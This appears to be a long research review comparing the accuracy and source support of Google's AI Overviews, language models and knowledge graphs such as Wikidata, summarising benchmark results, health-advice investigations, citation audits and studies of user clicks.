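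The researchers suggest that chemtrails fared better because that theory dates from the 1990s, and Google had already demoted problematic results about it after criticism in 2015. The theory about 15-minute cities is newer. The 12.5% applies only to that subject and to queries the researchers wrote partly to reflect conspiratorial beliefs. The ordinary results had similar problems, with links to YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. Google replied that the vast majority of AI Overviews provide accurate information and that, like traditional search, they aim to match web content to the words of a query.

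### Health advice and everyday questions

The best-known evidence on medical subjects is a collection of cases. In January 2026 The Guardian published an investigation of AI Overviews after health groups, charities and professionals raised concerns. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* summarises one case from the investigation, in which an overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists recommend the opposite, and a patient who followed the overview could become less able to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery.

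In another case, an overview listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without explaining that they vary with factors such as age, sex and ethnicity. Each number might be right for somebody, but a seriously ill person could read the list and conclude that they were healthy. SimpleQA could not detect this kind of error because its questions include everything needed to determine one answer. A search for "liver blood test normal range" leaves out facts the answer depends on, and a good reply would have to include that caveat.

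According to Briefly's *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm*, Google said that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It still withdrew some of the liver-test overviews within days. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that Google removed overviews only for the specific phrases that had been flagged, and that other health searches still produced them. The Guardian's reporters were looking for bad answers, so their cases can't be used to estimate what share of health overviews are wrong, but they show that the errors can be serious enough for even a low rate to matter.

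In July 2026, the American non-profit Common Sense Media published a larger audit, which assessed AI Overviews and AI Mode for children. Its researchers ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts and analysed over 2,100 generated responses, according to *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026). They rated both products an "unacceptable risk", partly because of inaccurate information, but also because the products completed homework, gave instructions for making deepfakes and handled mental health crises poorly. The rating is therefore weak evidence about accuracy. Google disputed the report.

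For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same ordinary questions every day for ten weeks and graded the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers in the UK. Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, and none repeated the main piece of misinformation associated with the more sensitive subjects.

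The chatbots did worse when a rule had changed or when it differed between the four nations of the UK. Several gave an answer for the whole UK that was true of only one part. Someone in Scotland could receive an accurate account of the English rules and have no reason to suspect that Scotland's were different.

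## Results when both kinds of system face the same questions

Ojha and Talukdar's crowd workers judged about 99% of a set of YAGO2 facts correct, and Oumi's test found about 91% of AI Overviews correct. The eight-point gap is not a fair comparison of knowledge graphs and generated answers, because the first percentage counts stored triples and the second counts answers to questions that OpenAI chose for their difficulty.

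A fair comparison puts the same questions to both systems on the same date. Otherwise a graph from 2014 and a model from 2026 would name different chief executives of Google, and each could be right for its time. The comparison also needs separate counts of right, wrong and unanswered questions. From these counts, one can calculate the accuracy among attempted answers:

right / (right + wrong)

Accuracy on answered questions is 86% for a system that gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and leaves 30 unanswered. It is 70% for a system that gets 70 right and 30 wrong. This measure ignores unanswered questions, so it has to be read alongside coverage.

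The reference answers should also come from a source other than the systems being tested. Researchers often break this rule because the easiest way to write thousands of factual questions is to generate them from the triples in the knowledge graph being tested.

None of the experiments below compares Google's knowledge panels with its AI Overviews. Most test research software and older models, so they are better evidence of how the two approaches fail than of how often current products make errors.

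### Popular and obscure entities

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked 16 language models 18,171 questions built from DBpedia and databases of films, books and academic papers. Each question asks for one property of one entity, such as where the basketball player Michael Jordan was born. The researchers left out properties that change over time and told the models to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence.

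They also sorted the entities by popularity, measured by votes or views where possible and otherwise by the number of recorded facts or works. The "head" group holds the most popular entities, which together account for a third of total popularity. The "torso" accounts for the next third, and the "tail" holds the rest. Popularity is so concentrated that the head group for films had 767 titles and the tail had 7.5 million.

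GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, had these results without search:

| Entities | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head (popular) | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 63% |
| Torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 63% |
| Tail (obscure) | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 54% |

GPT-4 got less than half as many answers right for obscure entities as for popular ones, but it also got fewer wrong because it abstained more often. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, got more wrong for obscure entities (38.6%) than for popular ones (30.3%), and its accuracy among attempted answers fell from 35% to 14%. An earlier Meta model, LLaMA-33B, almost never abstained and got 80% of all the questions wrong.

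Each group supplied about the same number of questions, although most searches are about popular things and most entities are obscure. GPT-4's overall score of 31% right therefore doesn't measure its accuracy on typical searches or on questions about typical entities.

### Why the graph cannot lose

*Head-to-Tail* gives no score for a knowledge graph, and there would be little point in calculating one, because the graph supplies the answer key and a correct lookup would always score 100%. A model that gives the true answer loses a point if the graph's triple is false. The test also has no questions about facts missing from the graph, so it cannot measure gaps in coverage, which are a graph's main weakness.

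The wording of the questions also helps the graph. One question asks who wrote *Choke*, "published in 1996". The reference answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title. The researchers added the year to tell similar titles apart, and GPT-4 should have used it. But people searching for who wrote *Choke* would probably leave out the year, and most of them would probably want Palahniuk.

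The test therefore measures how much of a graph's contents a model has memorised. It is good evidence that 2023 models could not replace a graph as a store of obscure facts, but it can't show which of the two is more often right about the world.

### Newer models, with and without search

Models have learned many more facts since then. SimpleQA also tests single facts, often about obscure subjects, so its results give a rough idea of the progress. Without search, GPT-4o got 38% right in 2024, and Gemini 3 got 28% wrong by 2026. Google and Oumi ran separate tests, so the gap between that 28% and the 9% for AI Overviews only roughly measures how much search reduces errors.

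*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) tested a model's memory by letting it choose what to write about. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, wrote an encyclopedia without search. It began with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote one on each suitable subject that the article linked to, and so on for about a million articles. A second model extracted up to ten claims from each article in a random sample and compared them with Wikipedia, which supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle the other 30.5%.

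The 1.2% figure understates the error rate, because some of the unsettled claims are surely false too. If all of them were, the error rate would be about 32%. The companion paper about the project's website, Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMPEDIA* (2026), acknowledges that the evidence cannot separate obscure knowledge from plausible invention. In one of its examples, an article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four claims out of ten and left six unsettled. The researchers then checked a selection of other reliable websites, which supported five of those six.

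The second model's verdicts are another source of uncertainty. In a small sample, a human annotator agreed with about nine in ten of its "supported" and "insufficient" verdicts. If Wikipedia in fact contradicted one in 33 of the unsettled claims, the contradicted share would rise from 1.2% to about 2.1%.

The share of claims that Wikipedia supported fell with distance from the starting point, from 94% one link away from Bush to 56% six links away. The share it contradicted stayed at 2% or less, so nearly all of the decline was matched by a rise in claims that it neither supported nor contradicted.

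The most relevant figure for a comparison with knowledge graphs may be the 43% of subjects that had no Wikipedia article, since DBpedia would have had little or nothing on them. The model wrote about them anyway. Where the researchers found usable evidence on other websites, that evidence supported 57.6% of the model's claims. They could not find such evidence for 28% of these subjects, and they warn that some subjects may not exist.

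### When software has to query the graph

A graph may hold the right fact and still be of no use if the software that queries it misreads the question. In *ChatGPT versus Traditional Question Answering for Knowledge Graphs*, Omar, Mangukiya and colleagues (2023) tested this by comparing an early version of ChatGPT, which had no search, with KGQAn, a program that translates English questions into graph queries. They used 450 questions about four graphs and ignored ChatGPT answers that were too recent for the graph to contain, so that both systems were compared over the same period.

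| Graph | Subject | Questions | KGQAn right | ChatGPT right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | General | 150 | 62 | 117 |
| YAGO | General | 100 | 68 | 59 |
| DBLP | Computer science papers | 100 | 54 | 13 |
| Microsoft Academic Graph | Research papers | 100 | 53 | 20 |

KGQAn should have had a large advantage, since the reference answers came from the graphs it was querying, but it got fewer than half of the DBpedia questions right. ChatGPT did much better on these, because DBpedia's facts come from Wikipedia and the model had been trained on plenty of text about the same subjects. But it did badly on the academic graphs, which hold facts such as who wrote a particular paper. In *Head-to-Tail*, GPT-4 also had its lowest scores on academic questions.

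The table's scoring favors ChatGPT, which got three attempts at each question and received credit if any of them was right. In its first attempt at the DBpedia questions, it got 88 right and 19 wrong, and left 43 unanswered. In its second, it got 109 right and 35 wrong, and left six unanswered. It therefore answered 37 more questions, with 21 more right and 16 more wrong, which is not clearly an improvement.

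Omar and colleagues' main measure reverses the result for DBpedia. Their F1 score combines precision, the share of a system's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of all the correct answers that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

KGQAn has an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 44 against ChatGPT's 23, even though ChatGPT got nearly twice as many questions right. Recall is calculated over the pooled answers to all the questions, so a question with 200 correct answers counts as much as 200 questions with one answer each. ChatGPT tended to name a few examples where the graph held a long list, so its recall was only 14%, although its precision was higher than KGQAn's (61% against 50%). The number of questions answered correctly is more relevant to someone looking up a single fact, while recall is more relevant to someone compiling a list.

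ChatGPT also handled misspellings better. The researchers misspelled five questions in five different ways, and ChatGPT failed on only one of them. KGQAn can fail when a name is misspelled because the name no longer matches the entity in the graph.

### A graph with a model as backup

The two approaches can also work in sequence. *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes WikiSP, a system that first tries to answer a question from Wikidata. If the query returns nothing, the system uses GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and labels the reply as a guess.

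On 454 questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-3 alone got 66.4% right, gave incomplete answers to 26.5% and got 7.1% wrong. When asked what Barack Obama had a degree in, for example, it named political science but left out law. WikiSP alone matched the reference answer for 75.6% of the questions. GPT-3's guesses for the rest were right for 15.2% of all the questions, incomplete for 5.5% and wrong for 3.7%.

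Xu and colleagues describe 3.7% as about half of GPT-3's original error rate, but the rate is that low only if users recognise and reject every wrong answer from Wikidata. WikiSP failed on 111 questions, and the researchers judged about 20 of those failures acceptable. If all the other failures produced wrong answers that users believed, the error rate could be as high as about 20%. The true figure would be lower because some of the failed queries returned nothing, and GPT-3 guessed instead.

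WikiSP shows what it looked up to help users notice mistakes. When someone asked where the film *A Bronx Tale* is set, it returned the place where the film was shot. A reader who sees the label "filming location" can tell that this is the wrong property and ask for GPT-3's guess instead. Users have a harder time noticing when the system has picked the wrong entity, which was the largest cause of failure, at 35%. Fictional characters were a common problem because Wikidata may have separate entries for the same character in a book and in a film.

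The answer key favours the graph here too, because the researchers dropped questions that Wikidata could not answer, such as those about countries' trade partners. Wikidata had no residence for the American revolutionary Patrick Henry, so the reference answer to "where did Patrick Henry live?" was his place of birth. WikiSP sensibly searched for a residence, found none, and was marked wrong.

### Adding web pages and graph data to a model

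Search engines now tend to give a language model both web pages and structured data. In *CRAG*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured what each contributes, using 4,409 questions about finance, sports, music, films and general subjects. For every question, they saved up to 50 web pages from the Brave search engine. They also built mock knowledge graphs with 2.6 million entities, which a system could query through 38 functions, such as one that returns a company's share price history. For questions about fast-changing facts, they collected the pages and graph data when they wrote the questions, so both sources were equally up to date.

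A right answer scores 1, no answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. With automatic grading, GPT-4 Turbo had these results on 1,335 of the questions:

| Information given to the model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 13.5% | 53.0% | 20.0 |
| 5 web pages | 35.9% | 28.2% | 35.9% | 7.7 |
| 5 web pages and graph data | 41.3% | 25.1% | 33.6% | 16.2 |
| 50 web pages and graph data | 43.6% | 30.1% | 26.3% | 13.4 |

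Giving the model five web pages raised the share of right answers by 2.4 points but more than doubled the share of wrong ones. The pages seem to have made the model more willing to answer, whether or not they contained the information it needed. Adding graph data produced more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the data being brief and precise.

The benefit also depended on the entity's popularity. With 50 pages and graph data, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose 7 points for moderately popular entities and 6 points for obscure ones, but fell 4 points for the most popular. The extra material could evidently interfere with the model's recall of well-known subjects.

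Some of the graph's contribution comes from the design of the test. The researchers generated 1,984 of the questions from graph data and put the same data into the mock graphs. They estimate that the saved web pages contained the answers to 74% of those questions and 93% of the questions people wrote from web content. However, the mock graphs included some realistic obstacles, such as entities with confusingly similar names.

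The retrieval was also crude by current standards. The system added extracts in the order the pages came until it had filled a fixed amount of space, and for more than 30% of the questions the answer was on a saved page but did not fit. Commercial products did much better on the same questions in 2024. Human graders found 62.6% of the answers from Microsoft Copilot Pro fully correct and another 11.7% useful despite minor errors, while 17.9% were wrong and 7.8% were missing. ChatGPT Plus got 25.0% of the questions wrong and left 1.9% unanswered, while an assistant from Meta, where many of the researchers worked, got 16.0% wrong and left 21.8% unanswered.

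Yang and colleagues then weighted each type of question by how often people ask it. Copilot's error rate fell to 14.3%, but ChatGPT's rose slightly, to 25.7%. A test that overrepresents hard questions does not necessarily exaggerate every system's error rate.

### AI Overviews and featured snippets on the same page

Google sometimes shows a generated answer and a featured snippet on the same live results page, which allows a direct comparison for the same question and date. Snippets are not stored facts, so this comparison does not test a knowledge graph.

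In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 queries about baby care and pregnancy on 8 and 9 April 2025. Most were questions people had typed into Bing, and 471 were versions of yes-or-no questions the researchers reworded to sound neutral, positive or negative. An AI Overview appeared for 84% of the queries, a featured snippet for 32.5%, and both for 322.

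Human coders found the overview and the snippet inconsistent in 32.3% of those 322 cases. The figure rose to 40.7% when they compared only the text Google had highlighted, which may be all a hurried reader reads.

Only 1.8% of the 322 cases were direct contradictions, such as "safe" against "unsafe". In 18.7% the two answers gave different numbers, and in 11.8% they differed in another important way, such as the age at which the advice applied. Questions beginning with "when" were the worst, with conflicting numbers in 57.4% of cases. The total makes many of these conflicts seem more alarming than they are, because two websites may give different ages for a stage of a baby's development without either being badly wrong.

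The coders judged whether the overview and the snippet agreed, not which one was right. When the two directly contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but the audit can't show which is wrong more often. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, since both answers may come from the same mistaken page. Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets suggested seeing a doctor or other professional, although many of the questions may not have needed such advice.

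The researchers also found 157 overviews that Google had generated and included in the page's code but hidden from users. About 16% of these were largely irrelevant to the query, compared with 1% of visible overviews, and 31% were consistent with the snippet, compared with 67% of visible ones. Google therefore seems to filter out some poor answers, but many conflicts remained on the page.

### Correctness, completeness, freshness and consistency

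Hogan and colleagues compare knowledge graphs and language models more generally, without measuring error rates. They consider models without search, so some of their judgments no longer apply to generated answers on a results page. The last column below adds the effect of search, based on their discussion of retrieval and on the tests of search products.

| | Knowledge graph | Language model alone | Effect of adding search |
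|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Errors usually come from the stored data | Can produce claims that no source supports | Better on obscure subjects, but wrong or misread pages add new errors |
| Completeness | Returns every match it holds | Often omits items from a list | Little improvement for long lists |
| Freshness | Can change at any time, but new facts need structuring first | Stops when training ends | Large improvement |
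| Consistency | Same result until the data change | May vary between attempts | Still varies, and the retrieved pages can change too |

Search has affected the freshness of generated answers the most. A model that can read news reports soon after they appear may be more current than a knowledge graph, because somebody has to turn the news into triples first. For share prices and sports scores, a graph connected to a live feed can be just as quick. Search does not guarantee a current answer, though. In May 2025, some assistants with search still named Francis as pope.

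Completeness has changed much less. Hogan and colleagues give the example of the thousands of musicians who have covered Bob Dylan's songs, with the information spread over music catalogues, personal websites and social media. A search engine can find many of those pages, but a model that reads only a few of them will produce a partial list. A knowledge graph returns every cover version it contains, which may also be far from all of them. Neither system can easily show how many are missing.

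The clearest remaining advantage of knowledge graphs is consistency. "Countries that are islands" and "islands that are countries" mean the same thing, and a programmer can prove that graph queries for the two will always return the same list. No such proof is available for a language model, which may give different lists for the two wordings.

In Omar and colleagues' test on the Microsoft Academic Graph, ChatGPT had the same outcome in all three attempts for 91 of the 100 questions, but it was right on only 15 of them. It was wrong on 23 and gave no answer to the other 53.

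## Whether a reader can check the answer

Unlike the researchers who ran these tests, readers have no reference answers. They have only the results page, so they need a source that contains the fact to check an answer. Generated answers provide links for this purpose. A knowledge graph can store a reference with each fact, but readers see it only if the search engine displays it.

### Citation recall and citation precision

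Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of its citations that support the statement next to them. A reader can't find full support for some of the answer when recall is low, and opens pages that don't help check it when precision is low.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, illustrate both measures with an answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. It had three sentences and three citations:

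- The first sentence described what the telescope is for and had no citation.
- The second stated that Webb had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, and also the Pillars of Creation. It cited a NASA page reporting that Webb had confirmed an exoplanet for the first time, which is a different claim, and a CNN page that covered only the Pillars.
- The third was about studying interstellar objects, and its citation supported all of it.

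Only one sentence in three had full support, so recall was 33%. Precision was also 33%, because the CNN page supported only half a sentence and so did not count. Liu and colleagues count a page that partly supports a sentence only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single citation does. For example, if one page reports that cycling improves cardiovascular health and another that it lowers cholesterol, both count towards a sentence that makes both claims.

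An engine can do well on recall and badly on precision, or the reverse. If it cited every page on the web after each sentence, recall would be high but almost every link would be useless. If it cited sources only for sentences it had copied word for word, precision would be nearly perfect, but the rest of the answer might have no source.

### Four search engines in 2023

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues ran 1,450 queries on four search engines that cited sources. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Human annotators judged the citations and rated how useful each answer seemed.

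| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The average recall of 51.5% owes a lot to YouChat, which often gave no citations. Without it, the average is 65%.

Annotators found YouChat's answers the most useful, although its citations were the worst on both measures. Usefulness and citation precision had a correlation of −0.96 across the engines, but this is limited evidence because there were only four engines. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the correlation. Bing Chat stayed close to the wording of its sources, so the links supported its sentences, but the sentences did not always answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition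 drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution.

Recall also varied by type of question. It was 63% for old Google searches with a short answer on Wikipedia, but 44% for the All Souls questions, which few web pages answer directly. When an engine finds no page that answers the question, it may still write an answer, leaving the reader nothing to check it against.

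These products have changed too much since 2023 for the percentages to describe the current versions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their method, which treated each sentence as one statement although a sentence can contain several claims.

### The claims in 7,583 AI Overviews

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* examines individual claims. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, its researchers collected 7,583 overviews that Google showed for trending queries. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into claims that a checker could judge separately. It split a short overview about the 2026 American football draft into 13 claims, including one that the first round would start at 8 p.m. on 23 April.

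The model compared each claim with the full text of the pages the overview cited, and gave the claim one of five labels. It labelled 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews. The other 92 overviews contained no claims or cited only social media, which the researchers did not collect.

| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports it | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 82,933 | 84.6% |
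| Vague | The pages support it less precisely | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. (a page gave this time for 2025) | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Cited pages conflict | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (another page gave 2023) | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (a page described a loop around it without entering orbit) | 2,609 | 2.7% |
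| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for Coachella 2026 | 6,840 | 7.0% |

The study counts "Clear" and "Vague" claims as supported and the other 10,816 (11.0%) as unsupported. Some unsupported claims may still be true. For example, AXS may well have had Coachella tickets.

Two people checked the model's work on 100 overviews. They found that only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were badly formed, but that the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six. In the football example, the overview listed ESPN among the broadcasters, but the model left this out of its 13 claims. The missed facts were never compared with the sources, so the 11.0% does not cover them.

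The same two people then judged 100 of the labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. They accepted all 60 labels that marked a claim as unsupported. The two they rejected, one "Clear" and one "Vague", were too generous.

That is reassuring about the claims the model rejected, but less so about the ones it accepted. One mistake in 20 is consistent with a true error rate of about 1% to 24% (Wilson interval), and the "Clear" label covers almost 83,000 claims. If 2% of those had no support, the unsupported share would rise from 11.0% to 12.7%.

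Health overviews had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%, although there were only 74 of them. Politics came next with 93.7%. Citing more credible websites made little difference to whether an overview represented its sources accurately, so choosing better sources would probably not solve the problem by itself.

### Social media pages and live forecasts

A reader could have confirmed some of the claims in the 11.0%. The researchers did not collect text from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar platforms, which supplied 14% of the citations. If a claim came from a YouTube video and appeared on none of the other cited pages, the model labelled it "Omitted", even though a reader could have watched the video.

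To estimate the effect, the researchers counted 5,658 "Omitted" or "Incorrect" claims in overviews that cited at least one of these platforms. If the platforms supported all these claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%.

The best case of 5.3% is too low. About 1,430 of those claims had the label "Incorrect" because another cited page contradicted them. Even if a video supported them, the cited pages would conflict, and the study would label the claims "Ambiguous", which also counts as unsupported. Counting them as unsupported raises the best case to about 6.7%.

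Live data caused the other problem. The audit found support for only 48% of claims in the climate category, where most of the failures came from weather queries. Google's overviews gave temperatures and chances of rain from a live feed and linked to weather sites, but the numbers on those sites had changed by the time the researchers' software read them, often hours or days later. The same happened with school closures during bad weather.

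These claims may have been accurate when Google displayed them, but they have little effect on the total. Only 128 of the overviews were in the climate category. If they were of average length, they contributed about 850 unsupported claims, less than one percentage point of the 11.0%. A reader who checks a morning forecast in the evening also has the same difficulty as the software, because the linked page no longer shows the morning's numbers.

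### Unsupported claims come in clusters

A reader may care less about the average claim than about whether everything in an overview has support. The overviews contained 12.9 claims on average. If each claim had an 89% chance of support, regardless of the others, the chance that all of them had support would be

0.89^12.9 ≈ 0.22

In fact, 3,141 of the 7,491 overviews, or 41.9%, had full support, almost twice as many as the calculation predicts.

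Differences in length explain part of the gap, because short overviews are much more likely to be fully supported. If half the overviews had five claims and half had 21, the expected share with full support would be 32% rather than 22%.

The worst overviews are better evidence that errors cluster. If errors were independent, about one in 5,500 overviews with 13 claims would have support for fewer than half of them. In the audit, 205 overviews, or one in 37, had support for fewer than half of their claims, and 64 of those had no supported claims.

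Errors would cluster if they shared a cause. For instance, when an engine retrieves a page about the wrong event, several claims can fail together. Several claims from a video that the researchers did not collect can also fail together, so some of the clustering comes from the audit itself. Still, a reader who finds one unsupported claim has good reason to check the others.

### Why another test found less support

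Oumi's test for The New York Times also checked whether the sources cited in AI Overviews supported the answers. The newspaper reported that the share of correct overviews without full support rose from 37% in October 2025 to 56% in February 2026. Of all the February overviews, 39% were both correct and fully supported.

The 56% is a share of whole answers and the 11.0% in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* is a share of claims, so the two figures don't contradict each other. An overview fails Oumi's test if it contains even one unsupported claim. By that standard, 58.1% of the overviews in the other study also failed.

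Although 56% and 58.1% are close, the two studies' results clearly differ when counted by claim. Oumi found support for only 67% of claims, compared with 89% in the other study.

The two studies checked claims against different evidence. A link in an AI Overview usually leads to a particular passage on the page, which the browser can highlight. Oumi used those passages, while the other study used the full text of each page. If the evidence for a claim is three paragraphs below the highlighted passage, the claim fails Oumi's check but passes the other study's. The 67% figure may therefore be closer to what readers find if they look only at the highlighted text, and the 89% figure may be closer to what they find if they read the whole page.

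The questions also differed. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, whereas many of the trending queries were about sport and entertainment, which news sites cover heavily. An engine may find less evidence for obscure facts.

The graders may also have differed in strictness. Oumi used its own model, HallOumi++, which distinguishes supported claims from those that are inferred or common knowledge. In the other study, the "Vague" label let inferred claims count as supported. Counting all "Vague" claims as unsupported would raise that study's figure from 11.0% to 15.4%, still less than half of Oumi's 33%.

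The rise from 37% to 56% is harder to explain. Oumi also found an increase when it compared only questions with a usable overview in both rounds, so a change in the questions did not cause the rise. The newer model may have relied more on what it learned in training, which could make its answers more accurate without making them easier to check. It may also have written longer overviews, which would contain more claims that could fail the check.

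### Where the links lead

Even when a page supports a claim, the reader has to decide whether to trust the page. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* compared the websites that overviews cited with the ordinary results for the same queries, using credibility scores from 0 to 1 that combine expert and public ratings. The cited sites averaged 0.73, while all the links on the first page averaged 0.61. But the top three ordinary results scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources (0.75 against 0.74), so someone who reads only the first few results would not get more credible sources by using the overview's links instead.

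Language models may have written some of the cited pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four generative search engines and ran the cited pages through an AI-detection tool. The tool labelled about 16% of 19,154 pages as AI-generated, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field. Detection tools make mistakes, and AI-generated pages can be accurate. But if a model made up a claim on the cited page, a reader who follows the link will find the false claim apparently confirmed. The researchers' software also failed to read 27.1% of the cited addresses, because the pages were inaccessible, missing or not text.

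The links may not include everything the engine used, either. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reviews studies of citations and cautions against treating citations as a complete record of the pages an engine retrieved.

Links also change from day to day. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* compared overviews for the same query on different dates. Only 0.24% of the pairs cited exactly the same pages, and only 0.06% had the same text. A reader who wants to check yesterday's overview will probably need a saved copy.

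### References in Wikidata

Wikidata attaches references to individual statements. Its entry for the painter Velázquez, for example, cites the Spanish Biographical Dictionary for both his date of birth and his date of death. A reader can check one fact against one source, whereas a typical AI Overview has about a dozen claims and eight links to match up.

*Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (Falquet and Aljalbout, 2026) notes that a Wikidata statement should have at least one reference. The rules exempt common knowledge, such as that the sun is a star, and facts that the subject itself shows, such as who wrote the Harry Potter books. *Assessing the Quality of Sources in Wikidata Across Languages* (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, 2021) found that 77% of statements had a reference in April 2020. Some of the other 23% did not need one.

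The researchers then tested 2,310 references, 385 in each of six languages, checking each against one statement it was supposed to support. Software checked the references that led to machine-readable records, and crowd workers read most of the rest. The references supported the statement in 91.7% of cases, ranging from 87.3% for Dutch to 94.8% for Swedish. The overall figure measures citation precision, but it weights the six languages equally, even though English supplied most of Wikidata's references. The figure for English was 91.2%.

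The sample included only references with working links. In a larger sample, the researchers found a web address for nearly every reference, but 13% of those addresses did not load properly. Multiplying the share of statements with a reference (77%), the share of links that worked (87%) and the share of references that supported their statement (92%) suggests that a reader could confirm roughly 62% of statements by following the reference. This estimate assumes one reference per statement and similar quality throughout, although some references serve over a million statements and others only one or two.

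References to a Wikipedia page supported the statement 98% of the time, compared with 90% for direct links to other websites. When a reference named only a source, such as a database, the researchers had to use the source's main web address, and 26% of those pages supported the statement. A reader with access to the source might still find the fact, but would have to search for it.

A statement copied from a vandalised Wikipedia article would pass this test, so the 98% for Wikipedia does not show that the statements are true. Amaral and colleagues therefore also judged whether each reference came from an authoritative source, and 67% did. For English, 91% did, mainly because many references led to scientific databases, which are reliable but often hard to read. In a separate sample of direct links, 68% returned data in a format meant for computer programs, and crowd workers sometimes reported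 that they could not access such a page when they had opened it but could not interpret it.

There appears to be no later study of this kind, and Wikidata has grown since. The 20% sample from 2020 held 196 million statements, which implies about 980 million in total. Falquet and Aljalbout report 1.62 billion by January 2025, so about two in five were probably added after the study.

References are also useful where experts disagree. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (Vitali and Pasqual, 2026) describes the dispute over the painting *Salvator Mundi*, which some scholars attribute to Leonardo da Vinci and others to his pupils. Wikidata can store several attributions, each with its own source, and rank them as preferred, normal or deprecated. A claim can be false even when it is credited to the right person, as when a graph records that Archbishop Ussher dated the creation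 of the Earth to 4004 BC.

### Missing sources in knowledge panels

The references help only if the reader can see them. The media scholar Heather Ford and the geographer Mark Graham argued in *Provenance, Power and Place* (2016) that facts tend to lose their sources as they move from Wikipedia into structured databases and on to search engines. Someone who sees such a fact in a search panel may be unable to find out who asserted it or whether others dispute it.

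Vitali and Pasqual explain that Wikidata can provide an accepted value as a plain triple, as well as in a full statement with its references and rank. A program that needs only the value can use the triple and omit the rest. For *Salvator Mundi*, it could display Leonardo's name without the competing attributions.

Google could keep more of this information. Its researchers designed Knowledge Vault to record where each triple came from, which is necessary for displaying sources. A small panel has little room for a reference beside every fact, but it could fit a link to a list of sources.

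At least some panels apparently still lacked source information in August 2026, when one falsely listed Sam Altman as dead and outsiders had to infer that the date came from Wikipedia. If the panel had linked to the article, a reader who followed the link after the first correction would have read that Altman was alive.

Some panels now show sources for part of their content, as Patricia Arquette's did for its AI-written overview. Nobody appears to have measured how often Google's panels give a source for individual facts, such as a date of birth. A reader who finds no source can look up the person on Wikidata and check the reference there, but Google may have taken the date from somewhere else.

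## What happens after a wrong answer is shown

The links beside a generated answer help only the readers who open them, and few do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing of 900 US adults who let an app record the pages they visited in March 2025. Pew repeated the participants' 68,879 Google searches in April and found that 12,593 produced an AI summary.

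| What the user did next | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The summary may not explain the whole gap. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants a link, while someone who asks when the clocks change may need only the answer. Pew also collected at most three source links per summary, so it would have missed a click on a fourth. Some users may have seen a different page in March from the one the researchers saw in April.

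Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided most of these problems by running a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 desktop Chrome users in the United States and had them use a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group saw Google as usual.

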